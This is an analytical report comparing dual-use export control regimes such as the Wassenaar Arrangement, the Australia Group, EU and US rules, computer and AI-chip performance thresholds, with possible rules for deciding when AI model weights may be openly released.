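# Dual-use export control lists as a model for deciding which AI models may be released openly

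## What are dual-use export control lists, and why compare them with rules on releasing AI models?

A dual-use export control list is a published list of goods, software and technical knowledge that need a government licence before export. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which governs such exports from EU member states, defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". The definition includes items usable for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The EU list has entries for lasers, computers, navigation equipment and marine technology.

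For almost every entry on these lists, officials must write a rule before they know who the buyers will be. Most buyers of an industrial laser want it for ordinary work, but a few want it for something dangerous, and officials can't tell them apart by looking at the laser. A rule strict enough to stop the dangerous sales also hinders a great deal of harmless trade. The Australia Group's *Introduction*, a short statement by a group of states that coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials, says that licensing should impede the production of chemical and biological weapons without interfering with normal trade for legitimate purposes.

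AI models pose a new version of this problem for governments. A model that helps a chemist or a programmer may also help someone plan an attack, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should do so. Export control is a natural place to look for one, because officials have spent decades deciding which dual-use items to control.

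Governments have also started to apply export controls to AI models directly. The US AI diffusion rule of January 2025 covered the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, describes this as a first for export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs dual-use export controls, never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The legal powers behind the rule remained in place. Earlier in 2026, a US government letter required a licence before two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, could go to any foreign person anywhere in the world. China's commerce ministry announced in October 2026 that exporters would have to register 40 more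 products, including AI products, before shipping them, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

### What a licence does

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction, and the exporter has to ask for it. In the US, under BIS's *§ 748.4 Basic guidance related to applying for a license*, the applicant for an ordinary export must be the exporter and must disclose the names and addresses of all parties. Under BIS's *Part 750*, officials then consider the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence they have. They may run a pre-licence check to establish who the recipient is and whether the recipient is trustworthy, and they take it into account if the customer or a foreign government prevents the check. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application. BIS must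 resolve it or refer it to the President within 90 days, not counting time spent on certain steps, such as pre-licence checks.

If BIS intends to refuse an application, it first writes to the applicant with the legal basis, its reasons (as far as secrecy allows), and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS notifies the applicant that it has changed its mind, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. A refusal blocks only the proposed sale, so the exporter can apply again to sell the same item to a different customer.

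An approval is just as narrow. It covers the items, end uses and parties in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice. The EU's individual export authorisation is similar, covering one exporter and one end-user. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of the EU regulation, describes looser, general authorisations for exports to certain destinations, such as Japan and the United States. These spare licensing officials from examining every routine sale to an ally.

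*Wassenaar Arrangement*, a chapter in a World Trade Organization publication by the secretariat of one of the export control regimes, lists five factors that licensing officials may weigh: the destination country, the security situation in its region, the sensitivity of the item, the credentials of the end-user and the stated end use. Four of these depend on who is getting the item, where, and what for, and only sensitivity is about the item itself.

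### The regimes behind the lists

A control that one country adopts alone does little good if the buyer can go to a supplier next door. Supplier states therefore coordinate through four main multilateral regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group deals with nuclear items and the Missile Technology Control Regime with missiles. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies. (The Wassenaar secretariat counts five regimes, since it includes the Zangger Committee, another nuclear body.)

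The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which Western states used from 1949 to restrict trade with the Soviet bloc. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 that an East–West focus was no longer appropriate, and CoCom ended on 31 March 1994. The Arrangement started work in 1996 with 33 founding states, including Russia, and now has 42. Its members maintain a munitions list, for equipment specially designed for military use, and a separate dual-use list with more than 1,000 items. Unlike CoCom, the Arrangement does not target any state or group of states.

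*The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) traces the group's origin to a United Nations investigation into chemical weapon use in the Iran–Iraq war, which revealed that precursor chemicals, equipment and materials had come from several Western states. Fifteen participants founded the group in 1985 to close this gap in export controls, and they extended it to biological weapons in 1991. Its participants are now 42 states and the EU, and its five common control lists cover items ranging from chemical precursors to plant pathogens. It is the only one of the four regimes to which Russia does not belong.

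The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group are informal bodies, and neither can compel a member to do anything. Wassenaar's founding document (1996) makes each decision to transfer or refuse an item the "sole responsibility of each Participating State". If one member refuses a sale and notifies the others, the others can still approve a similar one. Australia Group participants go somewhat further, with a "no undercut" policy on each other's refusals, but they also have no legally binding obligations. Both groups decide by consensus, so a single member can block a change to a list.

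A new entry on the Wassenaar lists has no legal force until a participating state writes it into its own law, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks each entry that comes from an international regime with a code letter (A for the Australia Group, W for Wassenaar). Adopting changes can take time. In September 2026 the European Commission updated the EU list to match decisions that Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had taken in 2025, and the changes then faced a two-month scrutiny period, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

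This arrangement has some appeal for AI because states can begin to coordinate before they are ready to sign a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international control of the computing power behind AI, takes Wassenaar as a possible starting point for that reason. It also argues that a body like Wassenaar would have to become much stronger to work, given the risks and incentives around the most advanced AI. That seems right for open release in particular, because a single permissive country is enough to make a model available everywhere.

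### Three ways to decide what needs a licence

A *performance parameter* is a measurable quantity whose value decides whether an item falls under control. For example, the US control list has an entry for certain thermal video cameras that run faster than 9 hertz, or nine frames a second, according to *Exportation Conditions* from the camera supplier RHP International. The entry's code, 6A003.b.4.b, is an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the label that each item on the US list carries. Cameras at or below 9 hertz can come under a different ECCN, 6A993.a, which appears in BIS's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components*. An exporter can look up the frame rate on the data sheet without guessing at anyone's intentions, and the same threshold applies to future cameras.

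An *enumerated item* needs a licence because the list names or describes it, regardless of how well it performs. Chemicals suit this approach. According to the Australia Group's *Activities*, all participants require licences for 89 chemical weapons precursors, which are ingredients that could be used to make a chemical weapon. Officials have already judged the danger, so the exporter only has to know which chemical is being shipped.

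A *catch-all control* requires a licence for items that appear on no list when there is reason to suspect the end use or the end user. BIS's guidance to exporters gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. The same order from a machine shop might be unremarkable. BIS calls such a mismatch a "red flag". Without one, a firm may normally rely on what its customer says. Once a red flag appears, the firm must inquire, and if the answers leave reasons for concern, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. It may not protect itself by telling its sales staff to avoid the subject.

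The government can also trigger a catch-all control. Under the EU regulation, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item once the authorities have told it that the item may be intended for certain uses, including chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An exporter that already knows of such a use must report it. In the US, the Commerce Department can send an individual exporter an "is informed" letter to notify it that a specific transaction or item now needs a licence.

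### Model weights and two kinds of release test

Training an AI model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called *model weights*, which are used with the model's code to run it. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send in requests. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model*, so users can run it themselves, alter it, and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own data. Özcan and colleagues distinguish open-weight models from traditional open source because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code.

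There are two main candidate tests for deciding which model weights a developer may publish. A *generality-based criterion* measures how broadly capable a model is, often through a proxy such as training compute. A *hazard-based criterion* tests whether the model gives real help with a named danger, such as making a pathogen or carrying out a cyberattack. The two can give different results. For example, a small model trained mostly on data about dangerous viruses could fall far below any compute threshold and still fail a hazard test.

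Compute thresholds and hazard-based tests both loosely resemble export controls. A compute threshold is like the 9-hertz limit for cameras in that it is a number the developer can work out. But frame rate describes what a camera does, whereas training compute describes what went into making a model and is only indirectly linked to what the model can do. Özcan and colleagues regard a related measure, the number of weights, as an imperfect proxy that still carries information. They note that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were roughly 400 times larger than others. A hazard-based test is more like the list of precursors, because it starts from the weapon and works back to the things that help someone build it. It is harder to apply to models, however, because a laboratory can establish what a chemical is, while evaluators have to probe a model to find out what it will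 help with and may miss something.

### Exporting and publishing

Export controls can apply to downloadable files as well as physical goods. The EU definition of export covers sending software abroad electronically and making it available in electronic form to people outside the EU. Published information is usually excluded from control by a specific exemption, so being electronic does not in itself put model weights outside the law.

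The important difference between a licensed export and an open release is whether the recipient is known. A developer that wanted to send a model's weights to one hospital abroad could name the hospital on a licence application and describe the intended use, and officials could check whether the hospital existed and whether its account was plausible. A developer that posts the same weights on a public website can't name the recipients or the end use, because anyone can download the file, that day or years later, and decide what to do with it. Of the five licensing factors that the Wassenaar secretariat lists, officials could still assess only the sensitivity of the item in the usual way.

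Open release is also permanent. Exported goods seldom come back either, and no licensing office can recall a chemical that the buyer has already used, but a shipment is finite. An exported laser is in one place, the customer may want servicing and spare parts, and the government can block the next order. Users can copy published weights and pass them on indefinitely, at almost no cost, which is why Özcan and colleagues write that such models come with "no undo button". Users can also remove built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, and licence terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it.

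Decisions about access are easier to revise when a model is closed. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that after the 2026 letter on Mythos and Fable, international access to the more widely used of the two resumed on 1 July with tighter guardrails. Anthropic could change the terms of access because it still held the weights.

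## How does the Wassenaar list draw lines with performance parameters, and how have those lines aged?

Many entries on the Wassenaar dual-use list set numerical performance limits. An underwater microphone may need an export licence because of the depth it can withstand, a laser because of its power, and a computer because of its calculating speed. These limits are easy to apply, but they become outdated as civilian products improve, and manufacturers can adjust a product to fall just below them. Computers are the most useful example for AI because, like AI models, they improve quickly and have far more civilian users than military ones, and because governments have spent more than thirty years trying to rate them for export.

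### How the list is organised

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) has nine dual-use categories: special materials, materials processing, electronics, computers (Category 4), telecommunications and information security, sensors and lasers, navigation and avionics, marine equipment, and aerospace and propulsion.

Each category has five parts. Part A covers systems, equipment and components, and Part B covers the equipment for testing, inspecting and producing them. Part C covers materials, Part D covers software, and Part E covers "technology", which in export control means technical knowledge. Governments can therefore control the means of making an item as well as the item itself. Stopping the sale of a fast computer would achieve little if the buyer could import the designs instead.

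The EU's dual-use list (2025) has the same layout and gives each entry a code. Under 4A003, a computer needs a licence if its rating exceeds 70 weighted teraflops, a unit explained below. Code 4D001 covers software for developing or producing computers, and 4E001 covers the corresponding technical knowledge, both with a limit of only 24 weighted teraflops. The lower limit makes sense because a buyer who learns how to build fast computers can keep building them.

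Other entries in Category 4 use criteria other than speed. One covers computers that can operate below −45 °C or above 85 °C, or withstand heavy radiation. Another covers "neural computers", whose hardware imitates the changing connections between neurons. But most neural networks ended up running on graphics processors and other chips that do ordinary arithmetic very fast, so this entry covered few of the computers that mattered for AI.

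The EU list also contains items that EU member states endorsed even though the regimes could not agree on them unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Quantum computers seem to be an example, since their entry in the UK government's list has no code letter for any regime. The limit for these machines combines the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) with the error rate. A machine with 34 qubits needs a licence only if its error rate is at most one in 10,000, while a machine with 2,000 qubits needs one whatever its error rate. A limit on the number of qubits alone would either miss small, accurate machines or catch many small, unreliable ones.

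### Basic, Sensitive and Very Sensitive items

The Wassenaar list has three nested tiers. Every dual-use item is on the Basic List, some are also on the Sensitive List, and some of those are also on the Very Sensitive List. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) gives the test for each tier. Sensitive items must be key elements "directly related" to advanced conventional military capabilities, and ordinary commercial materials and components should stay off that list. Very Sensitive items must be "essential" for the most advanced capabilities. For both lists, the capabilities must be ones whose spread would significantly undermine the Arrangement's objectives.

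A single kind of product can fall into different tiers. Survey ships use hydrophones (underwater microphones) to look for oil, and navies use them to find submarines. In the UK list, a hydrophone with high sensitivity but no compensation for its own movement has only the basic mark. One that has this compensation and can work more than 35 metres down is marked Very Sensitive.

Governments tell each other more about exports of Sensitive items than of Basic ones. Under the founding rules, members report their refusals to license Basic items to non-members in aggregate, twice a year. They report refusals for Sensitive items individually, within 60 days, and also give totals for the Sensitive exports they approved. *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, a US government page, describes a US commitment to share as much information as possible on shipments of Sensitive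 items to non-members.

The tiers also affect licensing. For Basic and Sensitive items, a government may issue a general licence that lets exporters ship unlimited quantities to a group of countries if they keep records. Very Sensitive items call for "extreme vigilance", which means a separate decision on each export. Officials from several agencies consider whether the quantity and technical level fit the stated use, and may visit the end-user. They may also require a promise not to re-export the item and proof that it arrived. These are recommendations, and not every member follows all of them.

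Most of this extra scrutiny depends on knowing the buyer, but anyone can download published weights. For them, a Very Sensitive tier could add little beyond a stricter test of the model itself.

### What qualifies an item for the list

To qualify for the list, an item must be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. The Arrangement's members then evaluate it against four criteria.

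The criterion of *foreign availability* concerns whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the Arrangement. If they can, a licence requirement may cost members sales without denying anyone the item. (Whether availability elsewhere should end an existing control is a separate dispute, which a later section covers.)

Members must also consider their *ability to control* exports of the item effectively. A large machine that needs regular servicing by its maker is a good candidate for control, unlike a cheap component that armies may find useful but shops sell by the million.

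A *clear and objective specification* lets an exporter and a customs officer examine the same product and agree on whether it is controlled. "Computers suitable for weapons research" would not meet this criterion, because almost any computer is suitable for some weapons research. The criterion explains much of the list's reliance on numbers.

Finally, an item controlled by another regime should not normally go on the Wassenaar list too, unless Wassenaar's purposes require wider coverage or the two regimes have different concerns.

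None of the four criteria covers the burden a control places on civilian users. Foreign availability comes closest, but it concerns whether a control would work, and a control can work well while blocking a great deal of useful trade. An open-release rule based only on these criteria would therefore leave out most of the case for publishing models.

Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, identifies three assumptions behind international export controls. They are that governments can know whom the controls are aimed at, can control the transfer of technology across borders, and can define the items. The list's selection criteria check the second and third assumptions. The assumption that governments can control transfer is very hard to sustain for published model weights. A performance parameter mainly helps governments define the items.

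### How to rate a computer

The current measure for computers is *Adjusted Peak Performance* (APP), the maximum rate at which a computer can add and multiply 64-bit floating-point numbers, adjusted for the type of processor. This high-precision format is common in scientific simulation. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of adjusted operations per second.

The calculation has three steps. The first is to find how many 64-bit additions and multiplications each processor can complete in one clock cycle. Multiplying this by the number of cycles per second gives the processor's peak rate, R. The second step is to multiply R by a weight, W. The weight is 0.9 for *vector processors*, which have built-in instructions for working on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The third is to add up the results:

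APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through a small server of that period. It has four processors, each running at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completing two operations per cycle. Each processor therefore has a peak rate of 5.2 billion operations per second, or 0.0052 teraflops. None is a vector processor, so the weight is 0.3:

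APP = 4 × 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00624 WT

The limit of 70 WT in the EU's 2025 list is more than 11,000 times higher. A modern server comes much closer. The highest rating AMD (2026) publishes for its server processors is 5.391 WT. A server with two of them would be rated at about 10.8 WT, or 15% of the limit. It would take 13 of these processors, working together as one machine, to exceed 70 WT.

The weights can make a large difference. The BIS guide rates two Cray supercomputers from the same period. The XT3, with 4,096 ordinary processors, had a raw peak of about 21 teraflops, and the X1E, with 1,024 vector processors, had about 18. But the X1E was rated at 16.6 WT and the XT3 at only 6.4. According to the guide, the higher weight for vector processors reflects how much of their peak speed vector machines achieved on the applications that concerned officials.

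The APP formula does not count memory or the speed at which data moves in and out, and it does not add together computers connected by an ordinary network. Under the BIS guidance, a cluster linked by Ethernet has the same rating as its fastest single computer, so a cluster of 10,000 small servers had the same rating as one of them. This let regulators focus on specially built supercomputers without requiring a licence for every office network, but it also means APP can't measure the capacity of a data centre that spreads one job across thousands of separate machines.

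For AI, the restriction to 64-bit arithmetic is an even bigger problem. AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, because neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic and chips can do it much faster. A processor that can't do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an APP of zero, no matter how many AI calculations it performs.

### How the computer limits rose

Before APP, governments used *Composite Theoretical Performance* (CTP), which rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The US applied it from August 1991 until April 2006. CTP gave partial weight to operations on shorter numbers, counting a 16-bit operation half as much as a 64-bit one. In this respect, CTP would have suited modern AI chips better than APP does.

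The limits in MTOPS soon became too low. In 1994 the US raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. It then divided countries into tiers and set stricter limits for countries such as China and Russia. The table shows the limit above which a civilian buyer in those countries needed a licence.

| Date of announcement | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
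| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years. Each increase followed progress in ordinary commercial processors. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 desktop computer as fast enough for the US government to restrict its export.

Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart proposed a theory of this process in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the US government that influenced the first limit in the table. They argued that controls on computers made sense only if important military applications needed fast computers, countries of concern could use them for those applications, and the computers had features that made control practical.

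These conditions set a lower and an upper bound on the limit. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computers that governments can no longer keep from a determined buyer. A limit below this burdens exporters without improving security. The upper bound is the speed that an important military application needs, since a higher limit would allow the export of machines fast enough for that application. As commercial computers improve, the lower bound rises. Once it passes the upper bound for a given application, no speed limit can keep determined buyers from getting the computers that application needs.

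Goodman and colleagues estimated that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond effective control, and that those of 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. In *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that their study had too little empirical evidence that such computers were uncontrollable. The study also had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them, although its terms of reference required it to.

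The second objection seems to me more serious for anyone borrowing this method. Officials can estimate the lower bound from sales figures and product catalogues, but to estimate the upper bound they need to know about secret weapons programmes. If they use only the lower bound, the limit will rise with the market, and nobody will notice when it becomes dangerously high.

Goodman and Wolcott returned to the subject in a 1998 study with Patrick Homer. They considered what makes a computer hard to control, including its size, its price, how many are in use and how much the buyer depends on the maker for support. They proposed rating a machine by its "end-user attainable performance", the highest performance buyers could reach without the maker's help, because buyers can import a small computer and then add processors. The later BIS guide rates a machine as shipped if only the manufacturer or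 its agent can unlock extra speed.

The same issue is harder to handle with open-weight models because users can fine-tune them, connect them to other software or give them more computing time for each answer. A test on the day of release measures the model as shipped, but end-user attainable performance is closer to what a regulator would need to know.

In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), the GAO concluded that limits on individual machines could not keep countries of concern from obtaining high-performance computing, because those countries could cluster many computers that each fell below the limit.

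CTP was also failing. According to the BIS guide, it greatly overstated the performance of systems built from ordinary processors compared with true vector supercomputers, so it ranked machines wrongly. The calculation had become difficult and sometimes required confidential details of a computer's design, and even then experts disagreed about the result. The US and Japan proposed APP in 2005, and Wassenaar's members accepted it unanimously. An advisory committee of industry and government representatives had developed the formula. The companies involved had the technical knowledge to do this, but they were also helping decide how regulators would rate the computers they sold.

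The limits kept rising even under the better measure. The US set its limit at 0.75 WT in 2006 and raised it to 8 WT in 2014, 29 WT in 2018, and later 70 WT. AMD's own ratings show why officials had to keep raising it. The top rating in the company's first EPYC server series, from 2017, is 0.2458 WT, and the top rating in the series it launched in 2024 is about 22 times higher. Two of the slowest processors in that newer series would together exceed the 2006 limit.

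If officials want to control only the most powerful machines, they have to keep raising the limit as ordinary machines improve, so repeated increases do not by themselves mean the control has failed. But a limit set relative to ordinary machines works only if the danger also comes from the most powerful ones, and some dangers stay at a fixed level of performance. If a particular weapons calculation needs 10 WT, it will still need about that much after ordinary servers have passed 10 WT, and raising the limit to 70 WT amounts to giving up on controlling that calculation.

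### The US limits on AI chips

In October 2022 the US introduced chip limits that were much better suited to AI. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip had a very high rate of computation and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data exchange condition was included because developers train large models on many chips at once, which have to exchange data constantly.

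The measure of computation is now called *total processing performance* (TPP). It is the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, then doubled because each operation includes both a multiplication and an addition. The regulations use whichever number length gives the highest TPP.

Nvidia's A100, then a common chip for training AI models, can perform 156 trillion multiply-and-add operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

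TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 was slightly over the limit of 4,800, and its connection to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. The A100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for both. Multiplying by bit length therefore keeps a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

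Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the newer and much faster H100. Neither chip needed an export licence, because the requirement applied only to chips that met both conditions. The slower connection was a handicap, but engineers could work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

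BIS responded in October 2023 by dropping the connection speed condition. Any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, including the A800 and the H800, now needed a licence. A buyer could still get around this threshold by replacing one powerful chip with several smaller ones, each below 4,800, so BIS added a test of *performance density*, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its performance density was 5.92 or more. Somewhat lighter rules applied to a middle band of weaker chips.

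The A100, for example, has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. If a manufacturer divided the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have a third of the area, so the density would still be 6.04 and each chip would still need a licence. Adding cheap silicon made with older processes wouldn't lower the density either, because the formula counts only the area made with advanced processes. To lower it, the manufacturer would have to accept less performance from the same amount of expensive, advanced silicon.

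Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, for the new limits. It has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. The middle band started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2, so the H20 was just outside both. It had far less computing power than the H100, which made it weak for training, but it could read from memory faster, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. That made it quite good for running trained models, because generating text depends heavily on memory speed. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China.

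BIS later used memory speed as a separate parameter. In January 2026 it allowed case-by-case approval of chip sales to China if the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Brussels Times reported that the European Commission's September 2026 update also added some advanced computing chips to the EU list.

A company can also get around chip limits without any change to the chips, by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. In November 2026 BIS introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to data centres that will supply significant amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. It exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Under this rule, officials have to consider who uses a chip and for what, as well as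 how fast it is.

APP and TPP now rate the same chip very differently. Nvidia's B300, an AI chip from 2025, can do about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Even with the higher weight for vector processors, its APP would be under 1.2 WT, less than a quarter of the rating of AMD's best server processor. Yet its TPP is several times the 4,800 limit. A regulator who looked only at APP would regard one of the most powerful AI chips of its generation as modest hardware.

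### What makes a parameter last

A parameter must be measurable in a way that people with opposing interests will accept. Under the BIS guide, a computer rating must be easy to complete, independent of software, and open to government audit, and it must produce a single number. APP meets all four requirements, since exporters can usually work it out from published specifications without running any tests.

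This convenience makes APP less accurate. According to the guide, tuning the software can double a computer's performance on some applications, and no simple rating can account for this. The result of a hazard-based test for AI models, by contrast, depends on the testers' skill and the software around the model, which is the kind of dependence the designers of APP wanted to avoid.

The parameter also has to track the use that officials fear. For example, the EU list exempts certain industrial lasers with an output of 2 to 6 kilowatts if the whole machine weighs more than 1,200 kilograms. The list doesn't give the reason, but weight matters much more on a vehicle or aircraft than on a factory floor. APP similarly tracked the feared use when the main concern was scientific simulation for weapons programmes. It stopped doing so when a new concern arose that depended on a different kind of arithmetic,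 even though the formula still measured the same thing.

Manufacturers will redesign products around any limit that costs them sales, and sometimes the result is good. The EU list exempts certain thermal cameras for cars if they work only in the vehicle they were made for and have a mechanism that disables them when removed. Redesigning a camera to qualify makes it less useful to an army. The A800 was a bad outcome because Nvidia reduced the chip's connection speed, which the rule limited, but kept most of its value for AI training. So a parameter should be one that a manufacturer can reduce only by making the product less dangerous. Performance density comes closer to meeting this standard than connection speed did. Safeguards in an open-weight model are a poor equivalent of the camera's disabling mechanism because users can remove them by fine-tuning.

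Even a well-chosen limit needs regular revision. Wassenaar's members review the lists every year, adding and removing entries. At their 2025 meeting, they dropped entries for certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. A fixed schedule helps because an outdated limit can otherwise survive when nobody has the time or political backing to change it. In the late 1990s, US law delayed some increases in the computer limits by 180 days so that Congress could review them, while new processors were arriving every few months.

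Even with an annual review, changes can take about a year to take effect. The EU list of November 2025 incorporated a Wassenaar list dated 5 December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). In the UK, the regulations to adopt changes from the 2025 reviews were due to come into force on 1 December 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a repost of the official notice.

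For goods, a delay of this length is usually tolerable, because officials who correct a loose limit can still stop later shipments. But no one can recall published model weights, so regulators of open release would have reason to start with a cautious limit and relax it on a schedule as evidence comes in.

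## How does the Australia Group name hazards item by item, and where does naming go wrong?

The Australia Group's lists name the things someone would need to make a chemical or biological weapon. Naming works well for chemicals and pathogens, which a laboratory can identify, but less well for equipment, which changes with industry. The Wassenaar Arrangement's attempt to describe hazardous software caused years of trouble, because programs that break into computers do many of the same things as programs that test their defences. A hazard-based criterion for AI models would run into the same problem, since regulators would have to describe what a dangerous model does.

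### What is on the lists

The group's five lists cover chemical weapons precursors, human and animal pathogens and toxins, plant pathogens, equipment for making chemicals, and equipment for working with biological materials.

The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) for precursors has 91 entries, each with a chemical's name and its number in a standard chemical registry. Neither always identifies the chemical. Some forms of a listed chemical, and some mixtures containing it, have their own registry numbers. The group therefore controls all chemicals with the same structural formula, regardless of name or number. A list of AI models would need a similar rule, because anyone can rename a model's files or fine-tune the model slightly.

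The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) has entries for 57 viruses, 22 bacteria, 22 toxins and two fungi. Exporting a listed pathogen requires a licence whether the pathogen is natural, modified in a laboratory or built there from scratch. The group can also remove entries, as it did with one virus in March 2026.

The same document controls genetic material, but only partly by name. Any gene specific to a listed virus is controlled. A gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus is controlled only if it represents a significant hazard to health or could "endow or enhance pathogenicity", which the group defines as being likely, when inserted into an organism, to make that organism easier to use for deliberately causing disease or death. Presumably the group distinguishes them because a bacterium has thousands of genes, and most have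 nothing to do with disease. But an exporter of such a gene has to predict what it would do in another organism, which is much harder than checking a name against a list.

The equipment lists control reactors, pumps, valves, fermenters, filters and similar goods. Each list also controls technical knowledge directly associated with its items. A licence to export a piece of equipment also permits the export of the minimum information the buyer needs to install, run and repair it. Software needs a licence only where an entry specifically mentions it, and few entries do.

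Australia Group participants consider four published factors before adding, changing or removing an item. The factors are whether anyone has used or sought the item for chemical or biological weapons, whether it has significant potential for such use, whether a control would hinder the weapons' spread, and whether officials could implement and enforce the control at a reasonable economic and administrative cost. The second factor lets the group act before an attack. The fourth comes closer than Wassenaar's criteria to weighing the burden of a control, although a control that is cheap to administer can still hold back useful research.

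### Limits and exclusions

Very few dangerous items are dangerous in every quantity and form, so the group often attaches a limit or an exclusion to a name. For example, under US rules that follow the group's decisions, a mixture needs a licence if any one of certain listed precursors makes up 30% or more of its weight (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions*, 2020). Without such a limit, a trace of a listed chemical could bring an ordinary industrial product under control.

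Equipment entries combine size with other features. In the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026), a reaction vessel needs a licence if it holds more than 100 litres and less than 20,000, and if every surface that touches the chemicals is made of one of several listed materials, such as glass or certain nickel alloys. The Australia Group also sets an upper size limit for heat exchangers and freeze-dryers, above which they are not controlled. The lists don't explain these upper limits, but very large equipment probably belongs to bulk industry and would suit a secret weapons programme badly. Wassenaar's limits for computers, by contrast, rest on the assumption that a faster machine is always at least as worrying as a slower one. A compute threshold for AI models similarly has no upper limit, because it rests on the assumption that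 more capable models are more dangerous.

Several exclusions protect medicine. Vaccines are exempt if a regulator has licensed them or authorised them for clinical trials. Botulinum neurotoxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, is also a common medical treatment. It is exempt when it is a pharmaceutical formulation for human use, packaged for distribution as a medical product, and a state has authorised its sale. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) exempts filtration equipment that its manufacturer specifies for kidney dialysis, and isolators specially designed for nursing infected patients.

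These exclusions work because the exempt product is harder to misuse, or at least comes in a form that an inspector can recognise. The chemical equipment list, for example, exempts equipment specially designed for civil uses such as food processing or water purification, but only if the design also makes it unsuitable for handling chemical warfare agents or their precursors. This is a demanding standard for AI developers, since a medical chatbot built on a general model may retain all of the general model's information about pathogens.

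The group also warns about some items it does not control. Fermenters of 20 litres or more need a licence. Smaller ones appear in a separate section of items that governments should draw to industry's attention, especially bulk orders and designs that work in combined systems. The pathogen list has a similar warning list that includes the tetanus bacterium. The group accepts that this organism is found everywhere, so a licence requirement would achieve little, but past weapons programmes have acquired it. A warning to suppliers is much less burdensome than a licence requirement, and an equivalent for AI could be a request that developers of borderline models run extra tests before release.

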